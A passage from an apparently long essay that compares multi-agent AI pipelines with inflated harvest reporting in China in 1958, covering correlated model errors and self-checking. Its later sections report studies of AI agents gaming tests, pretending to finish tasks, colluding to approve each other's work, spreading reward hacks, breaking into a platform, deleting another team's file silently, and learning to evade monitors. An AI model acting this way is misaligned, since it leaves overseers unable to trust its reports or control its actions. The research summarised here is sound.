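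All the models were small, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and they were asked to give the answer first, which is a poor way to use a model. Two models reasoned before answering anyway. Their errors were less correlated, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting. The results for the other models therefore probably understate how much voting helps current systems, though a vote among copies that reason first still approaches their most frequent answer.

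Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to remove by adding copies. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models infer their teammates' goals or intentions in cooperative tasks and games. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies all misread the same teammate fell only from 16 to 9 per cent. So when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time for the weaker model and about four times in five for the stronger one.

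### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another set, with up to ten options per question and 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

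Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Across ten models, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the correlation between shared errors on Fermi problems fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when they removed the problems with implausible reference answers.

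Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. Another panel had ten judges, made up of five much weaker open-weight models with two prompts each. Their error correlation was 0.21, so they counted as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar figure of 2.2 for nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of about a thousand items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one item.

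An effective number of 1.4 describes how much more information the panel gives than one of its own members. It doesn't mean that the three strong judges are worse than the ten weak ones, which were right only 63 per cent of the time. When all three strong judges agree, they are probably right, but mostly because each one is accurate. The second and third opinions add less than they appear to.

### When the orchestrator is a copy of its subagents

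An orchestrator often has to decide whether a subagent's answer is right without knowing the answer itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a simple way of doing this, using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judging models overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They also marked right answers as wrong when they had missed them, which led them to underrate better models.

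Suppose an orchestrator and its subagent each get 20 of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, and the orchestrator grades the subagent by comparing their answers. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the subagent will score 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, it will score about 65, which is also misleading but shows that something needs checking. An orchestrator that is a copy of its subagent therefore tends to be most reassuring about the mistakes it would have made itself. A real orchestrator usually does more than compare answers, since it can read the subagent's reasoning and sometimes the sources, so this calculation shows how bad the problem could get.

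The best argument that shared errors matter more than the number of levels comes from review by copies of the same model. Suppose that 20 per cent of a report's items are wrong, and that every copy of the model would make half of these errors. Each level of review by a copy catches half of the remaining errors that are not shared and adds no new ones. The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 15, then 12.5, then 11.25, but never below 10, however many levels are added. A single reviewer that caught half of all the errors, including the shared ones, would bring it down to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented. An experiment that varied both the number of levels and the mix of models within one system would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have run one.

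Several studies have tested how well models check their own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. They measured the gain from checking as

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, a little more from checking solutions from the same family, and most from checking solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. One harmless reason for the small gain from self-checking may be that some models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Qwen3 did this in 96 per cent of its solutions.

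*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how models judge their own errors, using six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

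When the models answered again without seeing the first answer, they still repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 79 per cent of the time. A narrower check worked better. The model identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and a fresh copy looked only for that detail, without knowing either answer. This caught 2,809 wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also rejected 1,064 correct ones. So a copy can sometimes catch an error when asked a different question from the one that caused it.

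Evidence from larger models is less clear. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language documents, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Opus then reviewed the documents in fresh sessions, and so did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Opus scored 28.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus did better on code, and the other companies' models did better on tutorials.

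Pairs of reviews differed more. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, and two reviews by Opus found 42.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52 per cent, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten the Opus pair only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The pairs also came from Opus's best run, in which it found 56 errors on its own, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Song lists many other weaknesses, including that no one had manually checked the program that matched findings to planted errors.

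A model can also score low on spotting its own errors simply because they are hard to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of two other models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just have been hard to find, rather than Gemini having a blind spot for its own work. GPT-5 was more reliable than Gemini at checking its own work.

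Models' tendency to favour text because they wrote it is probably a smaller and less consistent problem than people sometimes assume. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist verified corrections to their own drafts and found little or no such effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Even without this tendency, an orchestrator may accept its copies' mistakes, because it may find a wrong answer plausible for the same reason the subagent did.

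### Whether mixing models helps

Using several different models does not always remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from many companies. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

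At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively have the knowledge but that voting cannot extract it. This is weak evidence, because each question had four options and 15 random guesses would include a right answer on 98.7 per cent of questions. The comparison with the best model is more useful, but it also makes the vote look worse than it was. The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent and the vote beat 11 of them, so it was a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

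Other mixed teams show much the same pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half of the questions to choose the best team of five from their eight strongest models, then tested it on the other half. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images and gave more weight to the more accurate ones.

| Mixed team | Average member | Best member | Team's vote | Source |
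|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 75% | 90.5% | 84.3% | Manrique and colleagues |
| 5 small models, mathematics and knowledge | 61% | 86.8% | 83.2% | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| 17 models, general image questions | 79% | 86.3% | 86.7% | Bugaud |
| 17 models, image questions with several steps | 58% | 64.3% | 64.0% | Bugaud |

The votes score well above the average member, but about the same as the best one or worse. A plain vote counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's, so these results come from unequal ability as well as shared errors.

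Bugaud's 17 models belonged to eight families, and five of them were versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Their results correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, so mixing families made the results only somewhat more independent. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to roughly three independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of questions, depending on the dataset, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

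One remedy was to hold a vote within each family and count the result as a single vote. On the general image questions, this recovered about a quarter of the cases in which the majority had overruled the best model, but it lost some accuracy on easier questions. A softer version, which gave less weight to members of large families and more to families with a strong member, raised accuracy on all three datasets by 0.2 to 0.3 points. A program trained to choose among the candidate answers gained 0.6 to 2.5 points, though training it requires questions with known answers.

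Mixing different models worked better for estimates. On Fermi problems, the combined estimate of five models from different developers, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had an error about 26 per cent lower than the average member's, and lower than the best member's. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, which voting can't. If one model's estimate is ten times too high and another's is ten times too low, their geometric mean is exactly right.

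Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models. On one dataset, this raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The eleven models' vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the six leading models and 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 per cent against 68 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok. Independence therefore helps most when the best available models are not far ahead of the others.

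Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show that a limit remains even with the best possible way of combining answers. In their model, each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every AI model, plus some luck for each one separately. If each is right with probability α, the error rate of an unlimited number of them is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

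where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on a bell curve into a probability. The correlation ρ here applies to the hidden scores that produce the errors, so it is not directly comparable with the correlations measured above. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, about 12 per cent of answers remain wrong however many models one adds. With ρ = 0.25, it is about 5 per cent. Turkmen and colleagues also found that choosing models partly for the new information each one adds worked better than choosing the most accurate ones, on all three of their datasets. Mixing can therefore help, but the models need to differ in their errors, and different company names don't guarantee that.

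The most relevant test for orchestrators is probably *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). In one of its systems, an orchestrator wrote code and four reviewers commented on its security, correctness, efficiency and readability over several rounds. All were copies of one model with different instructions. These teams produced fewer security flaws overall, but certain kinds became more common. Mixing models from different families did not remove the problem, because the different models often missed the same flaws. This suggests that extra reviewers can improve code on average and still leave many programs open to the same attack.

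### When shared errors do less harm

Correlated errors hurt most when agents are supposed to check each other, but Beaumaster and Schrater point out that they can help when a task needs every agent to be right. Suppose two subagents are each right 80 per cent of the time. If the second checks the first, and the system fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared ones. If each instead writes half of a report that is useless unless both halves are right, the system fails 36 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared ones.

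The pump manufacturer report is more like the second case, because its five subagents study different topics. If copies all do badly on the same difficult companies, more of the reports on other companies will be free of errors. An investor who wants a second opinion on the debt figure is in the first case, so another copy is a poor choice. Changing the orchestrator's model would not recover a fact that a subagent left out, such as the acquisition.

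### Twenty-two provinces and thirty copies

The Chinese provinces of 1958 show that reporters can err in the same direction without being copies of one another. The 22 provincial governments had different leaders, crops and weather, but all of them overstated their harvests under the same political pressure. The formula's bias term was so large that the number of provinces reporting hardly mattered. By comparison, the ten models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on Fermi problems all erred in the same direction on 31.5 per cent of the problems, or 19 per cent when implausible reference answers are excluded. If each model had been equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others, all ten would have erred in the same direction on about 0.2 per cent.

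The provinces all overstated their harvests, but by amounts ranging from 13 to 308 per cent. Copies of a model tend to err in the same direction and by the same amount, at least on any one question. Because the copies also answer the same question, an orchestrator can mistake their agreement for confirmation. Each province reported only its own harvest, so Jilin's report could not confirm or contradict Shandong's.

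The comparison between Chinese officials and copies of a model is limited because many officials had better figures than the ones they sent, like the production team in Guizhou that kept four sets of accounts. Their reports could improve quickly when conditions changed, as those of Beijie's counties did once Beijing had begun famine relief. A subagent that has misread a table usually has no better figure to withhold, and a copy that reads the table in the same way will not find one either.

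## Whether those who report gain by pleasing those above

A wish to please can turn random error into bias even when no one lies. In the earlier example, a hundred communes each harvest 1,000 tons, and their honest estimates are 100 tons too high or too low at random. If each commune recounts once when its estimate looks disappointing, but never when it looks good, three-quarters of the final estimates will be too high, and the total will be 5 per cent above the harvest.

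How far each of the three views holds for a chain therefore depends heavily on whether its reporters have such a wish.

### What Chinese officials stood to gain

At party conferences in Nanning, Chengdu and Wuhan in 1958, Mao attacked colleagues who wanted slower growth. According to Fan and colleagues, he pressed Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, another senior planner, into openly confessing their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan, lost his post for being cautious. Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of Mao, rose from the Central Committee to the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party. In 1959 Mao purged Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the Great Leap at the Lushan meeting. Xinyang's inflated harvest projections came after that meeting.

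Mao also encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete. When superiors compare officials with their neighbours, an accurate figure looks like failure if the next county claims double its actual harvest. This helps to explain why each record yield in the summer of 1958 was soon followed by a higher one.

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, looked beyond a few famous careers and tried to measure how much ambition mattered across the country. They compared provinces whose leaders held different ranks in the party. The Central Committee had full members and, below them, alternate members. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty…*, explains that the Politburo had only about 20 seats, most of which belonged to founders of the party and veterans of its wars. A full member without such a record had little hope of getting in, though Ke's promotion shows that it was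 possible. Alternate members had more reason to impress Mao, because they could still hope to become full members, with much greater privileges and power.

Kung and Chen treated excessive grain procurement as a sign of political radicalism. They reported that the excess procurement ratio was about 3 per cent higher in provinces under alternate members than in those under full members. They linked the difference to about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people, and calculated that rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

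These numbers can no longer be relied on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including wrongly compiled indicators and inaccurate descriptions of some statistical models. The original data are unavailable. The journal refers readers to two re-examinations from 2014, one by Kung himself.

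Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members, on the assumption that they were otherwise similar. He still found a difference in procurement. But China had fewer than thirty provincial leaders, so few could have been close to the line. Both studies also measure how much grain officials took, which is only indirect evidence of what they reported.

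County returns from Beijie became far more accurate after Beijing began famine relief. This is more direct evidence about reporting, though it comes from a single prefecture. By then, a county that admitted a shortage could hope to receive grain. Some of the officials may also have changed.

### Prendergast's model of yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why a subordinate might tell superiors what they already believe, even in an ordinary firm. It considers workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's personal judgement. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises the set-up. A boss needs to estimate some quantity and has a rough estimate, B. A worker can produce a better estimate, S, by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the worker only by comparing the worker's answer with B.

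This rewards effort, because careful work usually brings the answer closer to the truth, and B is somewhere near the truth too. But it also rewards guessing B. In a simplified version of the model, the worker reports

report = (1 − k) × S + k × H

where H is what the worker has heard about the boss's opinion, and k is between 0 and 1. The better the worker knows that opinion, the closer k is to 1.

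For example, a county official's survey points to a harvest of 160. The official has heard that the prefect expects about 210, and k is one half, so the official reports 185. The prefect really expects 200 and knows that officials shade their reports halfway towards the opinion they think the prefect holds. The prefect can therefore work backwards:

(185 − 0.5 × 200) / 0.5 = 170

The answer is 10 too high because the official thought the prefect's opinion was 10 higher than it was. If the official had placed it 10 too low, the answer would have been 150. Such mistakes go in both directions, so on average they don't mislead a rational superior.

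The superior does lose information. When k is 0.9, the same calculation multiplies the official's mistake by nine, so a misjudgement of 5 becomes an error of 45. If the official knows the prefect's opinion exactly, the report repeats it and contains no information about the harvest.

A firm can avoid this by paying a fixed wage. The worker then has no reason to distort the answer, but also has less reason to put effort into finding it. Prendergast shows that firms may sensibly give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that workers' wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised.

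### Why 1958 departs from the model

Beijing was badly misled on average. Fan and colleagues think that Mao failed to allow for the exaggeration, probably because of wishful thinking, and they suggest that economists should add this to the model. Their explanation is plausible, but three features of the Chinese system could have produced much of the same result under a more realistic leader.

Officials in the Great Leap Forward gained by reporting more than their neighbours, whereas the worker in Prendergast's model gains by reporting something close to the boss's opinion. A worker who knows that the boss expects 200 has no reason to report 300, but a county secretary competing with other counties might have had one.

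In the model, B is the boss's own estimate, but in 1958 the centre's estimate of the harvest also came partly from the reports, and it rose through the autumn as more claims arrived. If officials always report a tenth more than their superiors expect, and the superiors move halfway towards each report, the expectation grows by 5 per cent a round. After ten rounds it is 63 per cent higher, even if the harvest has not changed.

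Finally, to correct reports, a superior has to know how strongly subordinates shade them. The state had just begun to base procurement on estimated output, and the pressure for record yields was new. So experience from earlier years, when some villages had hidden grain to keep it, was a poor guide to how much to correct. Still, Beijing's small safety margin looks careless given the absurd rice yields that some provinces claimed.

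### What takes the place of a career in AI

A subagent has no career and usually stops running soon after it returns its summary, but rewards shaped its behaviour during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer reads only the final report and, like Prendergast's boss, cannot check it, a false claim that every test passed scores as well as a true one.

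Chinese officials responded to rewards and punishments they expected, so new incentives could change their reports within months. A model's habits come from past training, so it may write what its scorers liked even when the current user would much rather have the bad news.

Punishing bad behaviour can make it harder to detect. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*). Similarly, a superior who dismisses officials for reporting shortages may teach others to hide them.

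### Agents that overstate their results

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the most common failures of this kind involved simple deception, such as pretending to have completed a task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. OpenAI's o3 model did so in 13 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 8.7 per cent. OpenAI then trained both to read and reason about a written rule against such behaviour before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

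The tests were designed to bring the behaviour out, so 13 per cent is not the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that the trained models may have done better partly because they recognised they were being tested. But a fall of this size suggests that training, which can create the behaviour, can also remove much of it.

False reporting is separate from cheating on a task, because an agent can break a rule and admit it, or follow every rule and exaggerate the result. Britain's AI Security Institute looked at both in cybersecurity tests of five models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. When the institute asked about what they had done, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some admitted the action but presented it as permitted. Such an answer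 would give a supervisor the facts but still mislead one who didn't know the rules well.

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much this matters. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider either figure reliable, but an evaluator who accepted the same outputs at face value would have credited the model with tasks more than twenty times as long.

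Some agents report selectively, which is harder to classify. Researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and a budget of $3,000. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents had several AI tools review their drafts, but gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. This is similar to recounting only the disappointing estimates.

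The same papers were full of doubts, however. One reviewer found the writing so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agents had done. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the research team, explains that the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings, without changing course. Officials announcing record harvests did not hedge like this. But in a longer chain, a hedged paper could have a similar effect, because an orchestrator that shortens it to two sentences will probably keep the finding and drop the caveats.

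### Agents that approve each other's work

Agents can also be too generous to one another. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang. Pairs of agents worked through ten tasks, such as testing code or querying a database, and judged each other's results. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of how the partner had done it. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters, and an agent could send at most 1,000 characters per turn.

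Following the rules therefore meant rejecting everything. The pair earned points for verdicts that matched the truth. Since 85 to 94 per cent of the work was correct, rejecting everything earned very few points. Across ten models, both agents broke the rule in 66 per cent of rounds, and at least once in 94 per cent of the ten-task sequences. Some pairs openly agreed to approve each other's work. In others, one agent began approving and the partner followed, or both approved without discussing it.

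Most of these approvals were correct, so they were not flattery in the usual sense, but they falsely implied that somebody had read the log. An orchestrator that counted approvals would treat every result as independently checked when almost none had been. The experiment also made the rule impossible to satisfy, which real systems presumably do less often.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

When villagers in Guizhou piled the rice from several mu onto one, the grain official recorded the weight correctly, but the yield was false. Similarly, when an AI agent games a test, its report that the code passed is true, but the code does not work.

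Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this kind of cheating passes between agents. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. If the test expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, for instance, an agent could cheat by writing a program that returned 5 for that one input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

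There were 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, whose results are below. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| A sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
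| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |

The sentence about acceptance produced the most revealing result about pleasing superiors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 6 to 44 per cent, though these agents had no cheat to copy and learned only what the system would approve. This result comes closest to a direct test of Lumbroso's claim that an agent can learn the supervisor instead of the task.

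Approval explains only part of the cheating, since a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a method, because it shows them a program that passed when every honest one had failed. Showing a lone agent a working cheat, with no author or label, raised cheating from 4 to 12 agents out of 60.

Cheating could also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

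This closely resembles 1958 in some ways. Newspapers published record yields as achievements, just as the shared record displayed accepted code, and in both cases honest work looked like failure. Seeing honest teammates fail was enough by itself to lead some agents to cheat. Of the agents that saw six teammates' correct code fail, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Provincial leaders who watched Pan Fusheng lose his post may have drawn a similar lesson.

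But the agents' cheating did not escalate, because a program can only pass or fail the test, whereas a county could always claim more than the last one. The habit also lasted much less time than an official's reputation and ambitions. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

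A less controlled study by Google DeepMind found that some agents copied cheating and others resisted it. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, and one discovered how to get trivial proofs past the automatic checker. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trick spread in 27 minutes. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter raised the alarm. Vaid notes that the agents who raised the alarm had no way to stop the cheating. Zhang Shufan in Xinyang was in much the same position when he gave the province an accurate estimate.

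Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents copied each other or were already inclined to act the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face after exchanging messages on a board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training as a subagent may teach models to go along with their peers, and quotes an agent that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

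### How far models differ

In all 84 of Vaid's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test even though it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Language models in teams therefore don't inevitably copy cheating they see.

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of many models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without telling anyone.

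The order of the models depends on the test. IT Brew reports that on CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest and best score, 11 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Any OpenAI models on that list must have scored at least 39 per cent, although they may have been older than the one that led Gray Swan's list. Vaid, however, cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

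Still, gaps this wide are hard to explain by ability alone. Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributed much of the behaviour to training. For someone choosing a subagent, the model's training may matter as much as an official's career prospects did in 1958.

### An experiment on signed error

Rates of cheating do not show whether subagents' reports lean towards what an orchestrator hopes to hear. For that, researchers need the signed error of each report:

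signed error = (reported value − true value) / true value

Researchers could give subagents the accounts of several hundred companies whose revenue growth, debt and profits are already known. One group of subagents would get a neutral brief. A second would be told that the orchestrator hopes each company is healthy, and a third that it hopes each company is weak, perhaps because the investor wants to buy it cheaply. If the subagents' average error (positive when they overstate a company's health) rises under the second brief and falls under the third, they are reporting to please. If it is equally high under all three, they share an optimistic bias unrelated to the orchestrator's wishes. If it is near zero under all three, most of the errors are noise.

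If errors in individual reports typically vary by about 20 percentage points, about 700 independent reports under each brief would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 3 points. Using the same companies under every brief would reduce the number of reports needed, because a table that all the copies misread would affect each group equally.

An orchestrator could also apply pressure after the report, by sending back every disappointing figure once and asking the subagent to look again, as superiors in Hunan did. Adding a second and a third level would show whether each level pushes the figure further. The researchers should also plant equal numbers of good and bad facts in the documents and count how many of each reach the top, because signed error would miss omissions. In the pump manufacturer example, the growth rate of 12 per cent was accurate, so its signed error would have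 been zero.

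## Whether the top has evidence other than the reports

An orchestrator that opened the pump manufacturer's annual report could learn that most of the growth came from buying a rival, even if every agent had left this out of its summary. Such evidence matters to all three views of what a chain does to error. If every level adds distortion, direct evidence bypasses them all. If higher levels try to correct the reports they receive, they can check those reports against it. It can also expose a mistake that all the reporters share, which a vote among them cannot do.

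The chance of being checked also changes reporters' incentives. Suppose a county secretary values the chance of promotion from an inflated harvest report at 10 points and would lose 100 points if dismissed for lying. If inspectors weigh the grain in one county in five, the expected penalty for lying is 20 points, which outweighs the gain. If they weigh it in only one county in twenty, the expected penalty falls to 5 points, and the secretary still gains by lying. This assumes that superiors punish lying, but in 1958 reporting an honest figure was often riskier than inflating it.

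### What Beijing could not see

Fan and colleagues argue that Beijing had no systematic way to verify the provinces' reports. China had closed its private grain markets and the state set prices, so leaders could not check the reports against market prices, which rise when grain is scarce and should have fallen sharply if the harvest had doubled. The party controlled the newspapers, which might otherwise have reported hunger, and filled them with claims of record yields. Leaders did tour the countryside, but local officials typically staged what they saw.

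The national statistics bureau relied on local bureaus, which local governments fully controlled during the Great Leap Forward. Fan and colleagues cite the memoirs of Xue Muqiao, a former director of the national bureau. He advised the heads of provincial bureaus to report whatever farm statistics pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later. Those who followed his advice could keep their jobs without losing the true figures, but Beijing could not use those figures until it asked for them.

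When Beijing did ask questions, it asked the same officials. A few of them reported grain shortages in 1959, and Beijing told them to find their own solutions. Several months later they replied that the problem was under control, although the famine had worsened.

However, the centre had some outside warning from low grain purchases and Xinhua's internal report of deaths in Yunnan. Part of the failure was therefore that leaders did not use this evidence.

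A small survey could have given them much better evidence. Suppose that communes had on average harvested 47 per cent of what they reported, and that this share varied between communes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If inspectors had weighed the grain in 30 communes of similar size, chosen at random from the 26,425, the average share they found would typically have been within 5 percentage points of the true average. Multiplying the estimate of 425 million tons by that share would have given a harvest of 200 million tons, give or take about 20 million. The inspectors would also have had to measure the fields and choose the communes themselves, to avoid being fooled like the grain official in Guizhou.

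### How the leaders found out

In Xinyang, local leaders tried to cover up the famine and kept starving people from leaving. Mao did not learn of it until 24 October 1960, according to Fan and colleagues, six months after the period in which at least a million people had died there. He then asked other leaders to visit different regions and sent his security guards to their home villages to tell him what they saw. The guards were not responsible for a harvest that they might exaggerate, and their accounts did not pass through county or provincial officials.

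Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his home area of Hunan in early 1961. Fan and colleagues write that he and other leaders realised only then how inflated the harvest figures were and how far the famine had spread. Local officials would have found it much harder to stage conditions for two months than for a short tour.

The delay probably caused many deaths. Fan and colleagues estimate about 4 million excess deaths in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. Deaths fell in 1961, when relief began, even though villages kept less grain per person that year than in any of the previous three. State granaries held 16.5 million tons of grain in 1960, about four times the record exports of the year before. The cities needed part of it, but the state could have sent some to the villages.

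Researchers abroad could also see that the harvest claims were false. Jones and Poleman (1962), in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China*, called the 1958 and 1959 figures "patently inflated" and put the 1958 harvest at 210 million tons, only 5 per cent above the later official figure. By the time they wrote, Beijing had cut its own claim by a third and begun to import grain, so Jones and Poleman had more evidence than the leaders had in 1958.

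Their later estimates were worse. They put the 1960 harvest at 185 million tons, about 29 per cent above the later figure, and assumed that the population had kept growing by 2.4 per cent a year. They had recognised that the 1958 claims were exaggerated, but they missed the scale of the famine. They worked largely from the party press, and Beijing published no harvest figures for 1960 or 1961.

### Later reforms of Chinese statistics

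China has since built some of the channels it lacked. The national statistics bureau runs survey teams that answer to Beijing instead of local governments, and larger firms submit their figures online directly to the national system.

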